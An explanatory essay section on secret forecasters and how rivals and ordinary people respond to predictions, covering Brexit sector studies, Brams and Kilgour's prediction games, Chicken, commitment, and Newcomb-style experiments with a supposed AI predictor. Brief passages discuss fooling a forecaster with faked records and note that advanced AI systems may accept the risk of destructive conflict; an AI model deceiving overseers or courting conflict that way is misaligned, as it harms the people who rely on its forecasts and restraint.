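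Practice may also help, since Jin and colleagues observed the excessive trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. But outsiders facing a secret forecaster seldom get quick feedback. To check a guess about a Greenbook, for example, they had to wait about five years.

In the grain market, people who infer too little from silence behave much like people who doubt that the forecaster exists. Outsiders who are certain it exists should pay 200 after silence. If they pay only 146, the operator can't tell from the price whether they have doubts or just haven't worked out what the silence implies. Either way, the operator can buy grain for less than it will be worth.

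### The British government's Brexit studies

In 2017 many people in Britain believed their government was hiding forecasts of the damage from leaving the European Union. David Davis, the minister in charge of the departure, had said officials had analyzed nearly 60 sectors of the economy. The government refused to publish the analyses, arguing that publication would weaken its negotiating position. Opponents of Brexit concluded that the findings must be bad, reasoning that a government with encouraging forecasts would want people to see them.

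On November 1, the House of Commons passed a motion requiring the government to give the analyses to a parliamentary committee. In December, Davis told the committee that the government had not assessed Brexit's impact on individual sectors. The committee then published most of the material it had received, which described the sectors and their existing regulations but contained no forecasts of how Brexit would affect them.

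The critics had inferred that the documents contained a bad forecast, but they contained none. Davis's earlier descriptions had encouraged this inference. Like Dye's uninformed manager, the government then couldn't easily prove that it had nothing to disclose, and only a vote in Parliament settled the question.

Their broader suspicion was more reasonable. In January 2018, BuzzFeed News reported on a separate government analysis that had been leaked. It estimated that after 15 years the economy would be 2% to 8% smaller than it would otherwise have been, depending on the deal. But the leak doesn't show that the government had such a forecast when it refused to publish the sector studies.

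It is also unclear how much the secrecy changed anyone's mind. Many critics already expected Brexit to be harmful before they heard of the studies, and they had a political reason to suggest that the government was hiding something. A survey of undecided voters before and after the refusal would have been a better test.

### Staying silent whatever the forecast

An operator can avoid these inferences by withholding every forecast, good or bad. If outsiders in the grain market know that the government would say nothing either way, they learn nothing from its silence, and the price stays at 130.

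When the forecast is good, the government is tempted to announce "no drought", which could cut the price from 130 to 100 and save it 30 on every sack. If it does, outsiders will infer from its silence in other years that a drought is forecast.

If outsiders are sure the forecaster exists, keeping the rule costs the government nothing on average, because it pays 130 every year, the same as its average price if it announced only good news. It therefore loses little by committing to the rule before it reads the forecast. If the forecast then turns out to be good, however, the government would gain much by breaking that commitment.

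Let k be the probability, in outsiders' minds, that the government would stay silent about good news. If they are certain that the forecaster exists, the chance of drought after silence is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7k).

With k at 0.9, this is 32%, and the price is 132 instead of 130. With k at 0.5, it is 46%. Outsiders therefore don't need to trust the rule completely, but if they half expect the government to break it, the government will pay substantially more when it stays silent.

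A sender can earn that trust by building a record of withholding good news. In *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb 2009), a sender who may or may not have news conceals some of the good news along with the bad. This sacrifices an immediate benefit but makes people less suspicious of the sender's other silences. Grubb uses the model to explain why companies such as Google chose not to give analysts quarterly earnings guidance. A company that never gives guidance reveals little by withholding it in a bad quarter, while one that suddenly stops is likely to alarm investors.

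Grubb also applies the model to Tony Blair, who as British prime minister refused to say whether his baby son had received the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Many parents feared the vaccine at the time because of a study that other researchers later discredited. Some people took Blair's refusal as a sign that the boy had not had the vaccine, but Blair's wife later wrote that he had. Blair had withheld reassuring news to protect his family's privacy.

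Other arrangements depend less on reputation. USDA's locked rooms make it difficult to release a favorable crop figure early. The Federal Reserve publishes its Greenbooks after a delay, which lets people check whether it kept optimistic forecasts private as well as pessimistic ones. An operator could also avoid keeping any proof of its forecasts. If it then claimed that no drought was coming, outsiders would have no reason to believe it, because it would want to make the same claim every year.

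The rule has to cover informal comments as well as formal announcements, because a spokesperson who denies false rumors of drought but declines to comment on true ones reveals the forecast. The operator of an oracle AI could adopt the same rule, but would have to apply it to every answer, even those that seem harmless. The predictor described earlier can't follow such a rule because it is meant to withhold answers only when the predicted harm is high enough.

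Outsiders must also believe that the operator would stay silent about a disaster, which may be less plausible than staying silent about good news. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance of drought and a 50% chance that the grain government has a forecaster. If they expect it to warn farmers of a drought and otherwise say nothing, its silence lowers their estimate of drought to 18%. If they expect it to announce only good news, its silence raises their estimate to 46%. A government that has never explained its policy may therefore reassure some people and alarm others by saying nothing, even if it has no forecast.

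## What does a rival do when it knows that its move will be predicted?

A government can hide its drought forecast by staying silent every year, but this doesn't work against the person a forecast is about. A general who expects an accurate enemy forecaster to foresee any plan can choose the plan that will draw the enemy response he most wants.

The player who forecasts the other's move is the predictor, and the other is the predicted player. If the predictor is never wrong and always makes its best response, the move that gives it the best outcome given the move it expects, it will act just as it would after seeing the predicted player's move. The predicted player should therefore choose as if it were moving first in plain view, even if both players move at the same moment and it never sees the forecast.

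### How accurate the forecaster has to be

In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) worked out what the predicted player should do if the predictor is sometimes wrong. Each player has two moves. The predicted player knows that the prediction is correct with probability p and that the predictor will act on it, but doesn't know what the prediction is.

One of their games, number 46 in Brams's catalog, has no story, but it fits the case of a factory and a regulator. The factory can obey a pollution law or dump its waste, and the regulator can trust the factory or inspect it. The table lists the factory's payoff first and the regulator's second, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst.

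| | Regulator trusts | Regulator inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Factory obeys | 3, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Factory dumps | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |

The regulator has a secret forecaster. It trusts the factory if the forecast is "obey" and inspects if the forecast is "dump". Write the factory's four payoffs as a11 (obey, trust), a12 (obey, inspect), a21 (dump, trust) and a22 (dump, inspect). A factory that obeys gets a11 if the forecast is right and a12 if it is wrong. A factory that dumps gets a22 if the forecast is right and a21 if it is wrong. Obeying is at least as good on average when

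p × a11 + (1 − p) × a12 ≥ p × a22 + (1 − p) × a21.

Let D1 = a21 − a12, the advantage of dumping when the forecast is wrong, and D2 = a11 − a22, the advantage of obeying when it is right. If both are positive, the condition becomes

p ≥ D1 / (D1 + D2).

For this factory, D1 = 4 − 2 = 2 and D2 = 3 − 1 = 2, so the threshold is 0.5 and the forecaster only has to be more accurate than a coin toss. But these numbers are ranks, so they give only the order of the outcomes. If dumping without an inspection is worth 9 to the factory instead of 4, D1 rises to 7 and the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 0.78.

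Without a forecaster, the players have no stable pair of moves. If the regulator trusts, the factory dumps, so the regulator inspects, the factory obeys, and the regulator trusts again. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random. With ranks as payoffs, the factory obeys a quarter of the time, the regulator trusts half the time, and each averages 2.5. With a forecaster that is right 90% of the time, the factory always obeys and averages 2.9, while the regulator averages 3.7.

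Obedience and trust are still not a Nash equilibrium, because a factory that was certain of being trusted would dump. Prediction sustains them because the factory can't switch to dumping and expect the forecast to stay the same. The factory's obedience is an existence effect because it depends on how accurate the factory believes the forecaster to be, and would be the same if this forecast were wrong.

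The result also depends on who owns the forecaster. Suppose the factory could predict the regulator instead. It would dump when it expected trust and obey when it expected an inspection. The regulator would average 4 − 2p by trusting and 3 − 2p by inspecting, so it would trust whatever the forecaster's accuracy, p. If the forecaster were perfect, the factory would always dump and the regulator would never inspect.

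Among 57 two-move games with no outcome that is best for both players, Brams and Kilgour found eight in which accurate prediction sustains cooperation that isn't a Nash equilibrium. Five of the eight resemble the factory's game, which has no stable pair of moves unless the players randomize. The other three have a single stable pair of moves, but both players would prefer a different outcome. In those three, the predicted player has a dominant strategy, a move that gives a better result whatever the other player does, and should give it up if the forecaster is accurate enough. The accuracy threshold is 0.75 when the outcomes' ranks are used as payoffs.

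Giving up a dominant strategy is controversial, because the forecast already exists by the time the player moves, and the dominant move gives a better result whatever the forecast was. The same conflict arises in Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted. Brams and Kilgour assume that the player compares the average result of each move. That is reasonable if the decision itself leaves traces that the forecaster can find, such as construction work visible to a satellite, since a different decision would then have led to a different forecast. It is harder to justify if the forecaster relies only on the player's past behavior.

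### Prediction in two nuclear crises

Brams and Kilgour apply their model to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with the United States as predictor. The Soviet Union could withdraw its nuclear missiles or keep them in Cuba, and the United States could blockade the island or bomb the missile sites. The ranks they assign to the outcomes give a threshold of 0.5. They suggest that President Kennedy correctly predicted that a blockade would be enough, and that the Soviet leaders, aware of American intelligence, chose to withdraw.

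The reported historical details don't fit a confident predictor. Kennedy put the chance of war at one-third to one-half, and American intelligence had underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba by a factor of four. The Soviet leaders could see the blockade before they decided, so they didn't have to guess how the United States would respond to its forecast. An open threat to bomb the missile sites later could explain the Soviet withdrawal just as well.

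Brams and Kilgour's other case is the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program. Here Israel is the predictor, and building weapons is Iran's dominant strategy. They argue that Iran held back because it knew that Israel and the United States could track its progress. Nuclear facilities take years to build, so the forecast would have depended on what Iran did. This makes the reasoning more plausible than in a game where both sides decide instantly.

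But economic sanctions were also hurting Iran. If they had made building weapons less attractive than a deal, cooperation would have been a Nash equilibrium without any forecaster. Brams and Kilgour think sanctions had probably not gone that far by 2015, but they don't measure Iran's preferences. They chose the payoffs for both crises after the outcomes were known, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

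### When the better predictor loses

Brams and Kilgour conclude that better information about adversaries tends to foster cooperation. But in the game of Chicken, it can reward aggression. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or hold course. A driver gets 4 for holding course while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 2 for swerving alone, and 1 if they crash.

Suppose the first driver has a forecaster and the second driver knows this. The first driver swerves if the forecast is that the second will hold course, and holds course if the forecast is a swerve. If the forecast is right with probability p, the second driver averages 4p + (1 − p) by holding course and 2p + 3(1 − p) by swerving. In the notation used for the factory, with holding course in place of obeying, D1 = 3 − 1 = 2 and D2 = 4 − 2 = 2, so the second driver does better by holding course once p exceeds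 0.5. If the forecaster is perfect, the second driver gets the best outcome and the first has to swerve alone.

*The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter by Brams in a book first published in 1983, identifies six two-move games, including Chicken, in which a perfect predictor suffers this way. The paradox arises only if the opponent knows about the predictor. In Chicken, a predictor whose opponent did not know about it could avoid every crash and hold course whenever the opponent was about to swerve.

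The paradox is weaker when a crash is much worse than losing. If a crash is worth −100 to the predicted driver instead of 1, D1 is 103 and the threshold rises to 103/105, or about 0.98. A forecaster that is right 95% of the time would then not help this driver, who would average −1.2 by holding course and 2.05 by swerving.

The driver must also know what the predictor wants. Someone who would rather crash than be humiliated will not swerve, even when the forecast clearly shows a crash coming. Suppose the forecaster is infallible and a crash is worth −100, but there is a chance r that the predictor is such a person. Holding course gives an average of 4(1 − r) − 100r and swerving gives 2, so even with an infallible forecaster, the driver should hold course only if the chance that the predictor would rather swerve than crash is above about 98%.

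*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a similar game between a human and an AI that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the AI is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1, because any larger number would leave it with nothing. The human wouldn't write 10, because the AI would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

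The human can gain from a large demand even if the forecaster is sometimes wrong. Suppose the forecaster is right with probability p, and whenever it misses, the AI expects a 5 and writes 5. Writing 9 then earns the human 9p on average, while writing 5 guarantees 5, so writing 9 is better if p exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. Writing 6 earns only 6p on average, so it beats writing 5 only if p exceeds about 83%. An imperfect forecaster therefore makes it more tempting to demand nearly everything than to demand slightly more than half.

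Readers of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online forum post about this game, noticed that the game resembles Chicken. One argued that the human wins because being predictable works like a binding commitment: the AI knows the human won't demand less. Another objected that the human is a predictor too, because the human's plan depends on knowing that the AI will give way. If the AI always wrote 5, a human who wrote 9 would get nothing. The human's advantage comes as much from the AI's predictable response as from its accurate forecast.

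Brams proposed to resolve the paradox of omniscience by letting players move again after their first choices. The philosopher Jeff Jordan argues in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) that there is no resolution if each player chooses only once. The two positions are compatible, because Brams's solution needs the extra moves that Jordan excludes. That solution can apply to rival governments, which can often back down from their first positions, but not to two drivers about to collide, who can't start again.

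The predictor's disadvantage may also disappear if both players predict each other. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) analyzes players who would correctly foresee each other's choice, whatever it was. Each must then assume that changing its own move would change the other's. Such a game has at most one solution, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In a symmetric game such as Chicken, the solution is the best outcome in which both make the same move, so both drivers swerve. Perfect mutual prediction is a much stronger assumption than owning a good forecaster, though Fourny notes that players would reach the same outcome if they merely believed in it.

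### When it is better to be unpredictable

The driver in Chicken wants the other player to foresee that it will drive straight, but a general choosing between two roads doesn't want the defender to predict which one it will take. Suppose the defender can guard only one road, and the general wins 1 if the chosen road is open and loses 1 if it is guarded. This game is called matching pennies, after a version in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't.

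If the defender's forecaster is right 90% of the time, the general loses 0.8 on average whichever road the army takes. D1 and D2 are both zero, so no level of accuracy makes one road better than the other. The general can counter the forecaster by choosing the road with a coin toss. A forecaster that can't foresee the toss will be right only half the time, and the general's average loss falls to zero. Accuracy therefore depends on how the predicted player chooses as well as on how good the forecaster is. Brams and Kilgour treat p as fixed, which is reasonable only if the player can't or won't randomize.

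A rival that chooses its move by coin toss must toss the coin after the forecast is made or hide the result from the forecaster. A computer's "random" numbers won't help if the forecaster knows the program and its starting value. Any fixed rule is also vulnerable if the players meet repeatedly. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) shows this for opponents who follow biased but deterministic strategies. The forecaster lists every strategy the opponent might be using and predicts the move that most of them imply. After each round, it discards the strategies that implied a different move from the one the opponent made. Each mistaken forecast eliminates at least half the list, so with 1,000 possible strategies the forecaster makes at most nine mistakes, however long the game continues.

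Randomizing can also undermine the cooperation between the factory and the regulator. Suppose the factory uses a hidden lottery to obey 26% of the time and dump 74%, and the forecaster can work out these odds but not the result. If each side's payoffs are its rankings of the outcomes, the regulator averages 2.52 by trusting and 2.48 by inspecting, so it trusts. The factory then averages 3.74, more than it could get by always obeying. A regulator that minded undetected dumping more would trust only if the factory obeyed more often, but the factory would still gain by dumping as often as the regulator would tolerate.

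### Misleading the forecaster

A rival that can't randomize can try to give the forecaster false evidence. The general could build camps beside the northern road and attack along the southern one.

In the factory's game, the forecaster's accuracy matters more when the factory dumps than when it obeys. Suppose the forecaster recognizes an obedient factory 90% of the time, so obeying is worth 2.9 on average. The factory then learns to fake its records so that, when it dumps, the forecast is "obey" with probability d. Ignoring the cost of the fake records, dumping is now worth 4d + (1 − d) on average, so it beats obeying only if the factory fools the forecaster more than about 63% of the time.

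A driver in Chicken who fears a crash has a reason to bluff that they will hold course. If the driver acts recklessly enough to convince the predictor, the predictor swerves. The driver can then swerve too and receive 3 without risking a crash. If the bluff fails, the driver receives 2, the same as for swerving without a bluff against a perfect forecaster.

Over many rounds, a player can use ordinary moves to shape a forecaster's model of it. *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* describes simulated players that use neural networks to predict each other. One type, Bob, predicts how the opponent will respond to each possible series of his moves and chooses the series with the highest expected score. Another, Alice, assumes her opponent is a Bob. She works out how her moves will change his model of her and plays to give him a favorable impression. Her method depends on knowing how Bob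 learns.

A rival usually doesn't know enough about a secret forecaster to be sure of deceiving it. The rival may not know which evidence the forecaster uses, and because it can't see the forecast, it can't check whether the deception worked before it has to move. A forecaster that suspects deception can also rely more on evidence that is hard to fake, such as the movement of a whole army.

### Committing before the forecast

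The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 that a commitment helps only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns of it. In the game of Chicken, a driver might tear out the steering wheel and wave it at the oncoming car. An accurate forecaster makes the waving unnecessary, because it would predict that a driver without a steering wheel will hold course. But the driver has to commit before the forecaster gathers its evidence, or be someone it would expect to commit. If the forecast is already "swerve", the other driver plans to hold course, and tearing out the wheel leads to a crash.

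Learning programs can find this strategy without being told to. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), two programs that could predict each other played Chicken repeatedly. When they ignored their effect on each other's learning, one ended up always holding course and the other always swerving. When they took that effect into account, one could steer the other toward the outcome that was better for itself. In two examples, one program mostly held course and its opponent learned to swerve almost every time. In one of these, the program that mostly held course was the one that assumed its opponent would adapt faster.

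Early commitment is dangerous if both drivers try it. Suppose each must decide whether to commit without knowing whether the other already has. Two uncommitted drivers both swerve, and an uncommitted driver always yields to a committed one. If c is the chance that the other driver has committed, committing gives an average payoff of 4(1 − c) + c and waiting gives 3(1 − c) + 2c, so committing is better if c is below 50%. If a crash is worth −100 instead of 1, committing is better only if c is below about 1%.

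Two drivers who each underestimate the chance that the other will commit can both commit and crash, even though neither wanted a crash. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* similarly argues that advanced AI systems won't necessarily avoid conflict just because it is destructive, since an agent that is uncertain about the others may consider the risk worth taking.

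### Will the predictor act on its forecast?

The predicted player chooses its move on the assumption that the predictor will respond to what it foresees. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that this response is not guaranteed if the predictor might be wrong. He studied a leader who moves first and a follower who sees a slightly unreliable signal of the leader's move. A forecast that is right 99% of the time is such a signal.

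*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested Bagwell's argument with students in Berlin. The table shows the payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first. The students saw only letters for the moves, so the labels are added here.

| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is bold | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is modest | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

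If the follower can see the leader's move perfectly, a bold leader gets 4.80 and a modest one gets 3.20, so the leader should be bold. Now suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time, and the follower is certain that the leader will be modest. The follower then treats a "bold" signal as an error and stands firm. A leader who expects this has no reason to be bold, so the follower's certainty is justified. The follower can't stay certain that the leader will be bold, because it would then yield whatever the signal, and the leader could get 6.40 by being modest.

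Bagwell concluded that even slight noise removes the advantage of moving first, but he considered only equilibria in which players don't randomize. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed that there is another equilibrium, in which players do randomize, that stays close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the Berlin game with 10% errors, the leader in this equilibrium is bold 90% of the time, and the follower always yields when the signal is "bold".

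Brams and Kilgour's formula also predicts that leaders will be bold. D1 is 6.40 − 1.60 = 4.80 and D2 is 4.80 − 3.20 = 1.60, so the threshold is 0.75. The signals in the experiment were above it, since they were right 90% or 99% of the time. When 1% of signals were wrong, 13 of 20 leaders were bold in the first round and 19 in the fifth. When 10% were wrong, the number of bold leaders rose from 7 of 20 to 14. In a separate group that played ten rounds with 10% errors, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9. Followers who received the signal "bold" stood firm in only 16 of 212 cases.

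People therefore tended to act on imperfect signals, and leaders learned to exploit this. But the leaders learned over several rounds, with full feedback after each, and knew exactly how often the signals were wrong. A government facing a rival's secret forecaster might get only one attempt and have to guess how accurate the forecaster is. The students' first-round choices when signals were wrong 10% of the time may be a better guide to that situation. Most leaders made modest choices in that round.

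A predictor may also have to pay for its information. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that if observing the leader costs the follower even a little, the leader's commitment can lose its value in many standard games. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to look, so the leader gains nothing by committing. By contrast, Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that in contests where the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy, at least one equilibrium preserves the full value of commitment.

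A predictor would do better in Chicken if it could commit to holding course whatever it forecasts. A rival that believed the commitment would swerve. But if the predictor forecasts that the rival will hold course, it can avoid a crash only by breaking its commitment, so the rival has reason to doubt that commitment. In the number-writing game, an AI that could commit to writing 5 would earn 5 instead of 1. Soares and Fallenstein's AI follows updateless decision theory, under which an agent is meant to follow the policy it would have wanted to adopt in advance. It has proved difficult to write an exact version of the theory under which the AI insists on 5, though one might expect it to.

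Causal decision theory, a competing account of rational choice, recommends actions based on what they cause. An AI that followed it would treat its forecast as settled and write 1. Training may affect which theory an AI favors. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that the language model Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to endorse causal decision theory after training on games against copies of itself. The result concerns the model's stated opinion, but a rival planning to write 9 would need to know what the model does when it foresees a 9.

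## How do people behave when told that an AI has already predicted their choice?

Most people whose behavior an AI system predicts have no opponent, unlike a factory or a general. An employer or a phone company forecasts what they will do and acts on the forecast before they choose. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, simplifies this situation to a choice between taking one box or both.

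One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. A player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is usually right has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. The player doesn't know what it predicted.

By causal reasoning, a player should take both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in the opaque box and taking both always brings $1,000 more. A player who reasons evidentially treats the choice as a clue to what the predictor foresaw. If the predictor is right with probability R, a player who takes one box can expect R × $1,000,000, and a player who takes both can expect $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. By this calculation, taking one box is better when R exceeds 0.5005.

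Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is right. In a survey cited in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, about 31% of them favored taking one box and 40% favored taking both. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues for taking both boxes and points out that what evidential reasoning recommends depends on what the player doesn't know. If the predictor sorts people into groups, a player who knows their own group and its forecast can work out how likely the box is to be full. Their choice gives them no further evidence, so evidential reasoning also recommends taking both boxes.

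### Giving up a sure dollar

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments on the problem, with 1,305 participants in total. Three used real money and one used stories. In the money game, Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants were told that an AI had predicted their choice and that Box B contained $3 only if it had predicted they would leave Box A behind. They were also told that nothing they did could change the contents, but they weren't told how accurate the AI was or what it had predicted. In fact, no AI made any predictions. In Study 1, for example, the program always put $3 in Box B.

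For comparison, other participants learned that a random device had determined what was in Box B, so leaving Box A only meant losing a dollar.

Study 2 also tested whether contact with the AI mattered. Some participants first had an eight-exchange conversation with a chatbot, which asked about a recent purchase and their attitude to luck. It was instructed to end by claiming to know what they would do next.

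Study 3 replaced the boxes with three stories. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, and chose to make an offer only if it predicted the candidate would not interview elsewhere. The candidate must now accept or decline an interview with another company. Declining corresponds to leaving the dollar. The table shows how many people gave up the sure reward.

| Study | Random device or no predictor | AI prediction |
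|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Study 2, without interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Study 2, with interaction | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| Study 3, stories (303 people) | 10.6% | 26.7% |

The conversation made no significant difference. Combining the first two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate an odds ratio of 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. The odds are the number of people who gave up the dollar divided by the number who kept it, so an odds ratio of 3.39 would raise the share who gave it up from 15.3% to about 38%.

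Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behavior. That figure is probably too high, because 15% to 26% of people gave up the dollar even when a random device had filled the box. Those people may have misunderstood the game or chosen carelessly, and some people in the AI groups presumably did the same. The announced prediction accounts for a difference of 15 to 30 percentage points.

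The estimated cost to participants also depends on the comparison group. Naito and Shirado use a group in which everyone took both boxes, and calculate that earnings fell by 10.7% if the AI always predicted one box and by 42.9% if it always predicted both. Compared with people who behaved like Study 2's random groups, the losses would be about 7% and 33%.

People also respond this way to predictions by human experts. When the stories attributed the prediction to a human expert, 36.6% gave up the sure reward, significantly more than the 26.7% who did so when it was attributed to AI. Part of the gap may reflect dislike of AI in hiring. One participant said they wouldn't want to work for a company that used AI to guess whether candidates were interviewing elsewhere, which is a reason to accept the other interview regardless of the prediction.

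### Why people gave up the dollar

Participants in Study 2 had no evidence that the AI was better than chance. After choosing, but before seeing the result, they estimated how often the AI would correctly predict their choice. Their average estimates were 62% without the conversation and 63% with it, compared with about 50% for the random device.

Other research has found a similar willingness to believe predictions. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people fake predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. People who found the astrological predictions convincing also tended to believe the AI ones. But ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain the behavior in the box experiment, where participants who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar.

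An accuracy of 62% is too low to justify giving up the dollar, even by evidential reasoning. If the AI is right with probability p, taking Box B alone earns 3p on average and taking both earns 1 + 3(1 − p), so Box B alone is better only if p exceeds two-thirds. At 62%, it earns $1.86, compared with $2.14 for both. Some participants believed the AI was more accurate than that, but estimates did not differ significantly between those who took one box and those who took both.

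Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely they expect their final choice to match the one they anticipate making. Someone might believe the AI foresaw their first inclination but still feel free to choose differently. The researchers inferred this trait from participants' choices instead of measuring it separately. Their model gave an 83% probability that the trait was stronger in the AI groups, which they acknowledge is not decisive.

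Some participants described evidential reasoning. One would normally have taken the guaranteed reward, but assumed the AI was highly accurate and concluded that taking only Box B offered the best return. Others seem to have misunderstood the rules, even though everyone had passed a comprehension check. Naito and Shirado quote six explanations from people who took one box, and in three of them the participant was trying to do the opposite of what the AI would expect. These participants guessed the AI would predict that they would play it safe and take both boxes, so they took only Box B. But if the AI had predicted that, Box B would be empty and they would get nothing. The quotations are only examples, so they don't show how common this mistake was.

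Some participants may also have left the dollar because they suspected that the computer could fill Box B after they chose, so that their choice could affect what was in it. This suspicion probably explains only a minority of one-box choices. People who held it should have rated the AI as almost always correct, but those who took one box did not rate its accuracy significantly higher than those who took both.

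The small stakes are another reason for caution. Participants had only a dollar to lose, so they had little incentive to think for long. Larger sums might lead people to notice the causal argument, but they could also strengthen the evidential one if the uncertain prize grew faster than the sure reward. The uncertain prize is three times the sure reward here, compared with a thousand times in Newcomb's original version.

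### Whether the prediction itself mattered

In the first three studies, participants saw nothing before choosing that depended on the AI's supposed prediction, so these studies could measure only an existence effect. There was no forecaster, so the effect came entirely from the belief that one existed, as when a false rumor of an informed trader leads dealers to widen their spreads.

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each. For about half, the AI always predicted that they would take one box, so Box B was always full. For the rest, it always predicted that they would take both, so Box B was always empty. In the first round, roughly half of each group gave up the dollar, with no significant difference between the groups, as one would expect before either had seen a prediction.

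After that, the share who gave up the dollar stayed about the same in the group whose Box B was always full, but fell to 30.6% by the fifth round in the group whose Box B was always empty. This is a content effect. Each prediction was still secret when people chose, but the AI made the same one every round, so people could guess it from earlier results.

Naito and Shirado point out that 30.6% is still twice the 15.3% in Study 2's random groups, and conclude that the AI influenced people even after five failed predictions in a row. But participants had seen only four rounds of feedback when they made their fifth choice. The prediction of "both boxes" also failed only when a participant took one box. Someone who took both every time saw the AI get every prediction right, so the 30.6% doesn't measure how people behave after a run of failures. Study 2's random groups made only one choice, so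 a better comparison would be with people who had found the box empty four times when it was filled at random.

The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and a prediction of "both boxes" did help cause that choice, because it left Box B empty and participants learned to take the guaranteed dollar. But they might have learned the same thing if the box had always been empty for some other reason, so the rise in accuracy is weak evidence that they deferred to the AI.

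### Earlier experiments with Newcomb's problem

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had already tried a version of the problem in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). At the end of a computer session, 40 participants could take only Box B or also take the 20 points in Box A. The instructions, which Neal quotes, attributed the prediction to a new MIT program that did not actually exist. They claimed that 92% of the people who had chosen only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who had chosen both boxes.

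In this experiment, 65% of participants took only Box B. Evidential reasoning favored that choice much more strongly than in the dollar experiment. At the stated success rates, Box B alone was worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points on average, and both boxes were worth 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5. Every participant heard about the program, so the result doesn't show how many would have taken only Box B if they hadn't.

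Shafir and Tversky attributed the choice to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence a settled outcome without believing they can. Neal objects that only about a dollar was at stake and participants spent little time deliberating. The same objections apply to Naito and Shirado's experiment.

People's choices can depend heavily on how researchers describe the problem. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two surveys about a hypothetical game show in which contestants could take or refuse $1,000. A machine that had never been wrong had already transferred $1 million to their bank accounts if it had predicted that they would refuse. In the first survey, 84.8% refused the $1,000, compared with 33.7% in the second.

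The second survey added a sentence saying that the machine collected its information before the show. It also asked comprehension questions about what would happen if the machine was wrong, whereas the first had asked only about correct predictions. The researchers suspect that the new questions mattered most, because they drew attention to the possibility that the money was already there whatever the contestant chose. But the researchers had also switched to a different recruitment website, so they can't tell which change made the difference. In both surveys, they excluded about 70% of participants, mainly for failing the checks.

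The share of people who take one box is therefore weak evidence about how a prediction influences choices unless a comparison group reads a closely matched description. Naito and Shirado's first two studies included such groups, so they are more informative than the earlier experiments despite their other weaknesses.

### When people see the prediction

*Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) tested how people behave when they see a real prediction before they choose. The 754 participants played the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Each had 200 points, worth £2. An AI trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used personal details such as age and income to predict whether they would give 0–50, 51–100 or 101–200 points. It had been right 62% of the time in tests.

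Seeing the AI's prediction did not, on average, significantly push people outside the predicted range, although the researchers had expected them to resent the prediction and defy it to prove their freedom. Seeing it did make people less generous. They gave 31.5% of their points, compared with 35.8% for those who didn't see it. This may be because a predicted range of 51 to 100 made 51 seem like an acceptable amount.

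Everyone in the experiment knew about the AI, but only some saw its prediction. Comparing those who saw it with those who didn't therefore measures the effect of seeing the prediction, not the effect of knowing that the AI existed. The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the prediction's content, which would require showing different predictions to similar people. The AI based its predictions on personal details, so people who saw different predictions also differed in other ways. Too few people received the lowest prediction for the researchers to analyze them separately.

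In another group, a person who had tried the AI decided whether participants would see its predictions. Some participants learned that this "human expert" had not found the tool helpful and had decided to withhold the prediction about them. Relative to the AI's predicted ranges, they gave less than the ordinary control group, which also saw no prediction. The difference averaged 4.1 percentage points and was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

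If the difference is real, people may respond to the reason for secrecy even when they know nothing about the forecast. But participants also learned from the explanation that someone considered the AI unhelpful. A clearer test would give different reasons for withholding the prediction without commenting on its quality.

### When a hidden score decides something about you

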